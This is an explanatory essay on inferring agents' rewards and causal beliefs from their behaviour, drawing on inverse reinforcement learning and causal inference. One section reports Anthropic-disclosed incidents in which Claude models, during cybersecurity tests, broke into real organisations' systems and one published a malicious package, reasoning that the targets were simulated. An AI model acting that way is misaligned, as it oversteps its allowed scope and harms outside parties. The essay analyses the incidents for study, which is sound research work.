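For example, suppose a traveller wakes each morning either at home or in town, and can stay or walk to the other place. Let β be 0.5, and suppose the traveller always takes the best action, to keep the arithmetic simple. The first reward below subtracts 1 for walking and adds 4 for a day in town. Setting h to 0 at home and 8 in town turns the first reward into the second.

| Situation | First reward | Second reward |
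|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, walk to town | −1 | −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3 |
| In town, stay | 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 8 − 8 = 0 |
| In town, walk home | −1 | −1 − 8 = −9 |

A traveller with the first reward wants to be in town. Staying there for good is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8, so setting out from home is worth −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, and setting out a day later is worth half that, 1.5. A traveller with the second reward gets nothing from being in town but enjoys the walk there. Setting out is again worth 3, and setting out a day later is worth 1.5. Both travellers walk to town and stay.

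Now suppose a flood destroys the bridge while the traveller is at home, and the traveller knows that anyone who sets out will end the day back at home. With the first reward, setting out yields −1 and achieves nothing, so the traveller stays in. With the second, setting out still yields 3, so the traveller leaves every morning despite never reaching the destination.

The two rewards lead to different behavior after the flood because the second gives its bonus of 4 for setting out. A bonus for arriving would make no difference, since nobody arrives after the flood. Ng and colleagues' original result covers bonuses for arriving, which leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues point out that this result doesn't cover all the rewards that fit one policy in one environment.

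The traveller might also keep setting out after the flood because it has the first reward and doesn't know that the bridge is gone. An observer who sees only the daily departures can't tell a false belief about the bridge from a love of walking.

### A bad planner or an unusual goal?

The traveller might also want to reach town, know that the bridge is gone, and set out anyway from habit. The model above excludes this by assuming that agents choose well given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward together with a *planner*, which is any function that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the person's biases, including any false beliefs.

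Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can ignore the reward in all of them. So whatever policy someone follows on the agent's behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some compatible reward.

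Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward, and argue that absurd explanations do well on this measure. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A short program can turn any explanation that fits the policy into either of these, by applying the planner to the reward to get the policy and then building the absurd pair from it. So neither pair needs a program much longer than the simplest explanation does. Preferring simplicity also doesn't determine whether the agent likes or hates what it pursues, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimize it adds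 only a few symbols.

The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. The reason for believing it is that a sensible planner would have to specify human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine.

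A defender of simplicity could also reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably contains something like a goal and a search for ways to reach it. That structure would be good evidence against the planner that ignores rewards, but it would not rule out the reversed pair, which contains the same search.

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They suggest building such assumptions into the inference. This is practical, but the answer then depends on the assumptions as well as on the behaviour.

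### Assumptions that restore identification

Economists most often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate p from the record and treat it as known. This removes most of the unknowns, but only by ruling out false beliefs. An observer who makes this assumption about a traveller who hasn't heard about the flood will conclude that the traveller likes walking.

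To learn about beliefs, the observer needs to know the reward instead, which is sometimes possible in games. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how professional players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They calculated each player's best serving strategy and found that most elite servers would win significantly more often by using it. Rawat and Rust explain that the same research can identify what servers believe about their chances, because the reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

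Knowing the reward is not enough to identify an agent's beliefs. With three states and two actions, 12 transition probabilities would remain unknown, and there are only 3 observed numbers. The rules of tennis reduce the unknowns, because a point can lead to only a few next scores. If we ignore faults, the server's belief about each direction is a single probability of winning the point. That still leaves three unknowns and only two observed frequencies at each score, so the researchers need assumptions that restrict the beliefs. They must also assume that servers choose well given what they believe. Otherwise, a server who knows the right odds but chooses badly would look like one who has the odds wrong.

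Once p and β are known, the observer can recover the reward by making other assumptions. One is that there is an *anchor action*, an action whose reward the observer already knows in every state. This supplies the missing number for each state. In a model of people reading serialised fiction, the anchor could be to stop reading, with a reward of zero. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an observer can choose any anchor value and still fit the policy. But in the travel example, an observer who anchors "stay" at zero will always recover the second reward. If the traveller actually has the first, the observer will wrongly predict that the traveller keeps setting out after the flood.

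Restricting the form of the reward can also work. If the observer knows that the traveller cares only about where it is, not how it gets there, then h must be the same at home and in town, and the reward is identified up to a constant. Rawat and Rust illustrate the benefit of separating out the reward with a simulated four-legged "ant". Researchers disabled two of its legs after training. A method that had copied expert behaviour without separating out the reward failed completely, whereas one designed to separate it out let the ant learn to crawl.

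Finally, the observer can watch the same agent in a second environment. After the flood, both actions at home lead to the same future, so the log odds of setting out equal the difference between the immediate rewards. That difference is −1 for the first reward and 3 for the second, so travellers who choose with the usual randomness set out on about 27% and 95% of days. Before the flood, the log odds also included β(V(town) − V(home)). Subtracting the log odds after the flood from those before it therefore gives the difference in value between town and home, and the formula for r then gives every reward up to a constant.

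Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two environments have sufficiently different transitions, or if the agent has a different known discount factor in each. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the requirement as a condition that no non-trivial potentials fit both environments. The requirement would fail, for example, if the traveller could also visit a port, because losing the bridge to town would not reveal how much it looks forward to being at the port. The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate in both environments. If the traveller hasn't heard about the flood, the calculation will give the wrong reward.

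### Which predictions survive

An observer who can't identify the reward can still predict some responses to change. Suppose the transitions stay the same and someone charges the traveller a toll of t for setting out from home. The two rewards still differ by the same potential, so the same actions are optimal under both. Setting out is now worth 3 − t, and a traveller with either reward stays home when the toll passes 3. But the flood changes the transitions, and the two rewards then lead to different predictions.

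The toll prediction does depend on the observer being right about the agent's beliefs. The traveller's original behaviour also fits an agent that believes its choices don't affect where it will wake up and that gets a reward of 1.5 for setting out for town. This agent would stop setting out at a toll of 1.5. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of prediction don't depend on the assumption used to pick out a single reward, although others do.

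### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide, in a real case, whether its Claude language models had acted on a false belief or disregarded the evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

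In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The incident that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public site that most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning described the internet as simulated throughout.

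Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output that the original had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access, and an agent with good reason to expect a simulation should read ambiguous outputs differently. But the evidence kept accumulating, and the original never ran systematic tests to find out whether the systems were real.

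The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the rate was close to zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Telling the model that its answer was a private note raised the rate from 13% to 27%. Since the privacy of an answer is not evidence about whether the internet is real, something other than the evidence was affecting what the model said.

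In the most informative tests, researchers edited the record and let the model continue from there. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless". When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

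These results count against the original explanation, that the model misbehaved only because of a false belief. They don't show how likely the model thought it was that the target was real. Suppose an agent goes ahead whenever the benefit of finishing the task exceeds the probability that the target is real multiplied by the harm it sees in attacking a real one. An agent that gives a 10% probability and considers the harm five times the benefit goes ahead, since 0.1 × 5 is less than 1. So does one that gives a 60% probability and considers the harm 1.5 times the benefit, since 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9. Both stop when the decisive line makes them certain that the target is real, even though the first went ahead mainly because it was mistaken and the second mainly because it was reckless.

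Another result fits neither a stable belief nor a stable goal. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The reminder's content was the same both times, so the difference looks like a quirk of what Armstrong and Mindermann would call the planner, a tendency for the model to carry on with whatever it is already doing.

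The other two incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth gave different results under the same kind of test. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with the target (69% before, 67% after). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission rather than whether it thought the target was real, although the operator's note may have served as an order as well as information.

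An unreleased research model comes closest to a case of false belief. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. Yet when researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed off every time.

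Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness about possible harm and biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for reading the model's internal activations found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considered inconclusive on their own.

Rebuilding the situation as a test does not remove the ambiguity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In each of those runs, its reasoning treated the systems or the people in them as fake, which was correct this time because the exercise was simulated. Anthropic reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about what the evidence showed.

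## If the goal is known, which causal beliefs still cannot be inferred?

Much of the ambiguity so far comes from not knowing the agent's goal. But even if the observer knows the goal, and knows that the agent correctly predicts the results of its usual actions, the agent can still have causal beliefs that its behaviour doesn't reveal, because different causes can produce the same results. Those beliefs start to affect the agent's choices when someone changes the environment.

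### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches to seeing, doing and imagining. *Association* covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. *Intervention* covers what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

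We can answer all three kinds of question with a structural causal model (SCM). It has hidden noise variables with a probability distribution and, for each observed variable, an equation that computes it from its causes and the noise. To predict the effect of an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a constant and leave the others unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, we run the model twice with the same noise, once with the change and once without.

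*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example with two coins that can be recast as a trial of aspirin. One coin determines who takes the aspirin. The other, which nobody sees, determines whether a person recovers only with aspirin or only without it. In the trial, 50% of people recover in each group. The result would be the same if aspirin did nothing and half of all headaches went away by themselves. In the first case, everyone who took aspirin and recovered did so because of the aspirin, while in the second case nobody did. A larger trial would not help to distinguish the two cases.

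### Which way does the arrow point?

A similar gap exists between the first two levels. Suppose half of a population exercises, and 80% of those who exercise sleep well, compared with 40% of those who don't. One agent believes exercise improves sleep (X → Y). Another believes good sleep gives people the energy to exercise (Y → X). The second agent also believes that 60% of people sleep well, and that two thirds of good sleepers and a quarter of bad sleepers exercise. Both agents expect 40% of people to exercise and sleep well, 10% to exercise and sleep badly, 20% to sleep well without exercise, and 30% to do neither. But if a law made everyone exercise, the first agent would expect 80% of people to sleep well, and the second would still expect 60%.

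The two diagrams are *Markov equivalent*, meaning they can produce exactly the same distributions. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) explain the reversal by Bayes' law. Since P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) both equal P(x,y), the probabilities for one direction of the arrow determine those for the other. They also give a test for larger diagrams. In the current terms of *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026), two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the set of links without their directions, and a v-structure is a place where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

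For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent because in each, once we know B, learning A doesn't help us predict C. A → B ← C is different because A and C are unrelated until we learn B. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, someone who sees wet grass and a dry sprinkler can infer that it rained. Passive observation can therefore reveal the direction of some arrows, but not of a single arrow between two variables. A third agent, who thinks a hidden trait makes people both exercise and sleep well, could also match the figures above.

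Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as "experimentally indistinguishable", but their definition compares only the distributions that the models produce when nobody intervenes. The exercise law would distinguish the first agent's model from the second's.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at the next. The second level *collapses* to the first for a given SCM if every SCM that implies the same associations also implies the same effects for every intervention. The set of SCMs for which this happens has measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution over SCMs has probability zero of being one of them. The third level likewise almost never collapses to the second. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that describe a system in coarser terms.

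"Almost never" here depends on drawing SCMs at random, but an agent's beliefs are not a random draw. An agent might prefer simple models in which many variables have no effect on each other, and such models also have measure zero. Ibeling and Icard prove a version that doesn't require a distribution over SCMs. They show that collapse is confined to a topologically small set, even for an observer who knows the order in which the variables occur. So researchers cannot statistically verify any assumption strong enough to let them infer counterfactuals from experiments in general.

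Such assumptions can still be true, and they can help a great deal. If all effects are linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve and no hidden factor affects two variables at once, passive observation is enough to identify the entire model. But to learn an agent's beliefs this way, an observer needs a reason to think that the agent believes these assumptions. The theorem also applies to levels as a whole, so lower-level data may still answer a particular higher-level question, or at least put bounds on the answer.

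### A medical AI with two possible world models

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this theory to an agent's world model. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to an SCM, which may differ from the real environment's SCM. The observer knows which variable the agent tries to maximise and sees the results of every action the agent can take. A belief is any probability that follows from the agent's SCM.

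An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its SCM correctly predicts the joint distribution of all the observed variables for every action it can take there. A grounded agent can be completely wrong about what would happen if something else in the environment changed.

In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Each patient's blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1, and patients come in five equally common types that nobody can see. The table shows how each type responds to the two treatments, with 1 for recovery and 0 for failure. The last two columns give two SCMs' predictions for a population in which a second drug has set everyone's blood pressure to 1.

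| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results (treatment 0, treatment 1) | Blood pressure set to 1: first SCM | Blood pressure set to 1: second SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Under normal conditions, the two SCMs agree about every type. An AI with either SCM is grounded and prefers treatment 1, which cures 60% of patients, while treatment 0 cures 40%. When the second drug arrives, an AI with the first SCM keeps using treatment 1, because it expects success rates of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. An AI with the second SCM switches to treatment 0, because it expects 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The SCMs disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood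 pressure is normally 0, and nobody has seen how these patients respond when it is 1.

This difference matters only if the AI knows about the second drug. Suppose it doesn't, but reads each patient's blood pressure before choosing a treatment. It will then treat everyone like its usual patients with a blood pressure of 1, who always recover with treatment 1 and recover half the time with treatment 0. It will choose treatment 1 whichever SCM it has, so the observer can predict the AI's decision better when the AI doesn't know about the drug.

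### Bounds on the preference gap

The observer doesn't need to know the AI's whole SCM to predict its decision. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that identifiability claims should concern a particular part of a world model and a particular use, and should ignore differences that don't affect that use. Here the relevant quantity is the *preference gap*, the success rate the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action because some other action is better under every SCM that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With two treatments, the two conditions are equivalent.

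To find the possible values of the gap, start with the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already 1. Setting it to 1 changes nothing for them, so a grounded AI must expect treatment 1 to cure them all, which is 40% of the population, and treatment 0 to cure half of them, which is 20%. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%, from every patient failing to every patient recovering. This gives

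- a success rate between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for treatment 1
- a success rate between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0.

The preference gap, which is treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0, is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Either treatment could be the better one, so the AI is not weakly predictable. The data still narrow the range of possible gaps, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1.

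Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are tight, meaning some SCM reaches each limit, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them. The second SCM in the table reaches −0.4.

The same calculation shows when the observer could make a prediction. Let g be the difference between the two success rates among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the example. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if the share of such patients exceeds 1/(1 + g), which is two thirds here. Even if g were 1, its maximum, the share would have to exceed half, so this sort of prediction works only when the change puts most patients in a condition they were already in.

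### Weaker and stronger assumptions

The bounds widen if the AI's predictions are slightly wrong or if its goal differs slightly from the one the observer assumes. Bellot and colleagues calculate both effects for the medical AI.

| Assumption | Treatment 1's advantage is at least | Treatment 0's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI is approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
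| The AI has a proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the AI's distribution for each treatment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in *total variation distance*, which means that it can put up to 10% of the probability in the wrong place. Bellot and colleagues estimated the limits by sampling distributions at random, which missed the extremes, but the limits are easy to calculate exactly. The lowest success rate the AI could expect from treatment 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the highest it could expect from treatment 0 rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the first limit is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The same method gives a second limit of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

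In the third row, the AI has developed its own measure of recovery. The observer assumes that when the official measure records a recovery, the AI's measure does too at least 90% of the time. The AI must then expect treatment 1 to succeed in at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of cases. But nothing limits how often it counts an official failure as a success, so it could expect treatment 0 to succeed every time. The lower limit on the difference between the treatments is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Even if the AI agreed with every official recovery, this limit would rise only to −0.6. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, both limits fall to −1.

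Data from more environments can narrow the bounds. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both its patients' blood pressure and their diet, and 40% of patients already have the intended values of both. Treatments 1 and 0 cure 100% and 50% of these patients, which gives the same bounds as before. Suppose the AI is also grounded in a second hospital with the same kinds of patients, where doctors have fixed blood pressure but not diet. There, 80% of patients have the intended diet, and the treatments cure 90% and 50% of them. Treatment 1's success rate after both changes must be between 0.72 and 0.92, and treatment 0's between 0.4 and 0.6. Treatment 1's rate is therefore higher by at least 0.12, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

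Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such an environment never widens the bounds. An observer who also sees how the agent's decisions change across many interventions may be able to recover an approximate causal model, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.

Knowing part of the AI's causal diagram also helps. Suppose the observer knows that the AI thinks no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. The AI must then expect everyone to respond like the patients whose blood pressure is already 1, so the gap is exactly 0.5. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption, which applies only after taking another observed variable into account, still narrows the bounds. The observer would have to learn this part of the diagram from something other than the data used to compute the bounds, because both SCMs in the table fit those data and neither satisfies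 the assumption.

### Changes that nobody has specified

So far, the AI has known exactly what would change. Suppose instead it knows only that the causes of blood pressure will be different in some way. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the observer has seen. One reason is that the AI might think every patient's blood pressure will be the opposite of what it would have been before. Nobody has seen any patient in that condition, so the AI could also believe that treatment 1 will cure everyone and treatment 0 no one, or the reverse.

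A little information about the change makes the AI more predictable. Suppose it moves to an older population, where it knows that 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, but not why. According to the earlier bounds, treatment 1 would fail at that blood pressure for at most 60% of all patients. Of every 100 patients, 90 now have that blood pressure, so treatment 1 must work for at least 30 of those 90. Treatment 0 would work for at most 80 of them. Among patients with a blood pressure of 1, the gap is therefore at least 30/90 − 80/90, or about −0.56. By the same reasoning, it is at most 1 − 10/90, or about 0.89. Bellot and colleagues' formula gives the same lower limit but an upper limit of 1, and they note that the formula isn't always tight. Because the gap could still be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

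### What does the agent believe about fairness and harm?

An observer cannot infer some beliefs even when nothing in the environment changes. Under a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is fair to a person if it would have given them the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an AI thinks its decisions are fair in this sense.

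Suppose an AI lends money and 70% of its borrowers in one group repay. A grounded AI knows this figure, but nobody can observe how many of the same people would have repaid if they had belonged to another group. The AI could believe that none would have, or that all would have, so the gap it believes exists between the two rates could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the repayment rate, this interval has a width of 1 and contains zero. We therefore can't tell from the AI's behaviour whether it considers the decision unfair or close to fair.

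Bellot and colleagues also consider *direct discrimination*, which compares what would happen if someone set a person's group to one value or the other and held everything else constant. This is an interventional question, and they show that behaviour does constrain the AI's answer. But the interval they derive also always contains zero and is at least 1 wide. Its lower limit is the share of people who belong to the first group and succeed, plus the share who belong to the second and fail, minus 1. Since nobody is in both groups, the two shares sum to at most 1, so the lower limit can't be positive. By a similar argument, the upper limit can't be negative.

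Behaviour reveals more about the AI's beliefs about harm. Under a common counterfactual definition, treatment 1 harms a patient relative to treatment 0 if the patient would have recovered with treatment 0 but doesn't with treatment 1. Let h be the share of patients the AI believes treatment 1 would harm in this sense, and let E₀ and E₁ be the success rates of treatments 0 and 1.

1. All of these patients recover with treatment 0, so h is at most E₀.
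2. They all fail with treatment 1, so h is at most 1 − E₁.
3. Everyone else who recovers with treatment 0 also recovers with treatment 1, so E₀ − h is at most E₁, and h is at least E₀ − E₁.

Together these give

max{0, E₀ − E₁} ≤ h ≤ min{E₀, 1 − E₁}.

In the medical example, E₀ = 0.4 and E₁ = 0.6, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from none to 40% of its patients. The theorem that Bellot and colleagues print has different limits, max{0, E₀ + E₁ − 1} and min{E₀, E₁}, which are the limits for the share of patients whom both treatments would cure. They also come to 0 and 0.4 here, so the mistake is easy to miss. But among patients with a blood pressure of 1, where E₀ = 0.5 and E₁ = 1, the printed formula gives a harm of exactly 0.5. The right answer is zero, since treatment 1 cures all of them.

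Splitting patients by blood pressure also tightens the overall bound if the AI believes neither treatment affects blood pressure. Nobody with a blood pressure of 1 is harmed. Among the other 60%, each treatment cures a third, so treatment 1 harms at most a third of them, or 20% of all patients. Both SCMs in the table give exactly this figure, because treatment 1 harms only type 3.

The lower limit is less useful for an agent that maximises the success rate, because such an agent picks treatment 1 only if E₁ is at least E₀, and h can then be zero. The observer can set an upper limit on how much harm the agent thinks its preferred treatment does compared with the alternative, but can never show that the agent thinks it does any harm.

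### How much depends on the assumptions?

These bounds depend only on the results of each treatment, not on which treatment the AI chose. The observer could have learned those results from a clinical trial without involving the AI. Grounding lets the observer infer the AI's beliefs from these facts about the patients. It is similar to the economists' assumption of rational expectations but weaker, because it requires the agent to be right only about its own actions in a familiar environment. If the AI chose treatment 0 under normal conditions, the observer would learn that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one.

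It is reasonable to assume grounding for an agent that learned by trying each action many times and seeing what happened, but less obviously so for a language model that learned mainly by predicting text. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why learning to predict observations need not teach a model to predict interventions, at least in the worst case. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents, finds a similar gap in practice. GLM-5.3 was the best model in its main panel at forecasting quantities, but another model was better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. Most models predicted the direction better than chance, but nearly all were worse at predicting the size of the effect than a baseline that always predicted no effect. These models could still be grounded in an environment where they had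 enough practice, but an observer shouldn't assume so just because they forecast well.

Bellot and colleagues assume only that some SCM accounts for the agent's decisions, not that the agent stores equations anywhere. They cite a theorem by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont showing that such an SCM exists whenever an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms. But their SCMs don't allow variables to affect each other in a loop, so the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters.

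Agents may also be unsure which causal model is right. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) assigns probabilities to many models and updates them after each intervention. For a single decision, this uncertainty makes little difference as long as the models agree about the order of causes, because we can treat which one is right as another hidden noise variable and combine them into one SCM. But an AI that learned from its first patients on the second drug would soon have a different SCM, and bounds based on its old beliefs would no longer apply.

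The assumption that the agent maximises expected utility connects its beliefs to its actions. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the agent reliably avoids an action only if another is better by some margin. The observer then needs the preference gap to exceed that margin. The relaxed assumption covers an agent that doesn't notice small differences, but not one that follows a different kind of rule. For example, developers might train a medical AI never to give a treatment that it thinks would harm a patient, even if it has the highest success rate. The AI's choices would then depend on its counterfactual beliefs, and the observer could not predict those choices from the success rates alone.

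## Which experiments reveal an agent's model of the world?

Interventions can reveal causal beliefs that don't show in an agent's ordinary behaviour. An observer who can intervene has to choose which interventions to make and how many, then infer the agent's beliefs from how it responds.

### How many interventions does a causal diagram need?

It is easier to start with an observer who wants the causal diagram of the world itself and can see the result of every experiment. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments this takes. In each one, the observer randomises some of the variables, which cuts every arrow pointing into them. If a randomised variable is still associated with another variable, it must affect it. But the experiment hides whatever normally affects the randomised variable. So for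 any two variables:

- randomising just one of them shows whether it directly affects the other
- randomising neither shows whether there is a direct link, but often not its direction
- randomising both shows nothing about the link.

In the worst case, every pair of variables needs one experiment that randomises just one of the two, and a second that randomises either neither or only the other. An observer who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments for N variables, if N is more than 2.

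Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. The observer can label the eight variables with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises just one of the pair. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so the observer never sees what affects it. A fourth experiment, in which the observer randomises nothing, fixes this. Seven variables don't need the label 111, so three experiments are enough. In general, the number of experiments needed for N variables is log₂N, rounded down, plus 1. A thousand variables need 10 experiments instead of 999.

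These counts assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the observer has enough data to detect every association. They would also apply to an agent's own diagram if the agent reported what it expected each experiment to show. An observer who sees only the agent's choices must first infer those expectations.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

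An experimenter can probe an agent's model by varying a probability until the agent's choice changes. *Math for AI safety* gives an example with two treatments. Treatment A works only in patients whose hidden variable is 1, and treatment B only in patients whose hidden variable is 0. The agent wants to cure as many patients as possible. Let a be the cure rate it expects from A when the variable is 1, and b the rate it expects from B when the variable is 0. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and watches which treatment it picks.

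The agent expects A to cure a share αa of patients and B to cure (1 − α)b. It picks B when α is small and A when α is large, and it switches where

αa = (1 − α)b.

If the agent switches at α = 0.25, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so a = 3b. This means the agent believes that A is three times as effective in the patients A suits as B is in the patients B suits.

This gives only the ratio of a to b, because an agent with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 switches at the same point as one with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. To find a and b themselves, the experimenter can set the variable to 1 in every patient and offer a choice between A and a third treatment, which the agent knows cures a share c of patients whatever the value of their hidden variable. If the agent abandons A when c passes 0.6, then a is 0.6 and, from the ratio, b is 0.2.

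The calculation assumes that the agent values every cure equally. An agent who thought A and B equally effective, but cared three times as much about patients whose variable is 1, would also switch at α = 0.25. The wife's bets on her husband's recovery raise the same problem, but here the experimenter can solve it. When every patient's variable is 1, the extra value applies equally to A and the third treatment, so it cancels and comparing them gives a. Comparing B with the third treatment when every variable is 0 gives b in the same way. If both are 0.4, the switch at 0.25 shows that the agent values the cures unequally. This experimenter sets the probability of each state, whereas Karni, Schmeidler and Vind had to ask the agent to imagine it.

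The method can also reveal which way an arrow points in an agent's model. In the exercise example, agent E believes that exercise improves sleep, and expects 80% of people to sleep well if everyone has to exercise and 40% if nobody may exercise. Agent S believes that good sleep makes people exercise, and expects 60% either way. Each agent now has to guess whether a randomly chosen person slept well, and gets 1 for a correct guess. With probability q the experimenter makes the person exercise, and otherwise keeps them awake all night. The agent knows q but not which of these happened.

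E thinks the person slept well with probability 0.8q, so it starts guessing "well" when q passes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. S thinks the probability is 0.6q, so it starts when q passes about 0.83. When the experimenter forbids exercise instead of requiring it, S switches at the same point, but E now expects only 40% to sleep well, so it would guess "badly" at every q. The experimenter therefore replaces the sleepless night with a pill that guarantees good sleep. E's probability of good sleep becomes 0.4q + (1 − q), which falls to 0.5 when q reaches about 0.83.

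The observer can calculate from these switch points that E expects exercise to double the share of good sleepers, so E's model has an arrow from exercise to sleep. S expects no effect, so its model has no such arrow. The guesses don't show whether S thinks sleep affects exercise, because S's reward doesn't depend on exercise. To find out, the experimenter would have to reward guesses about exercise too.

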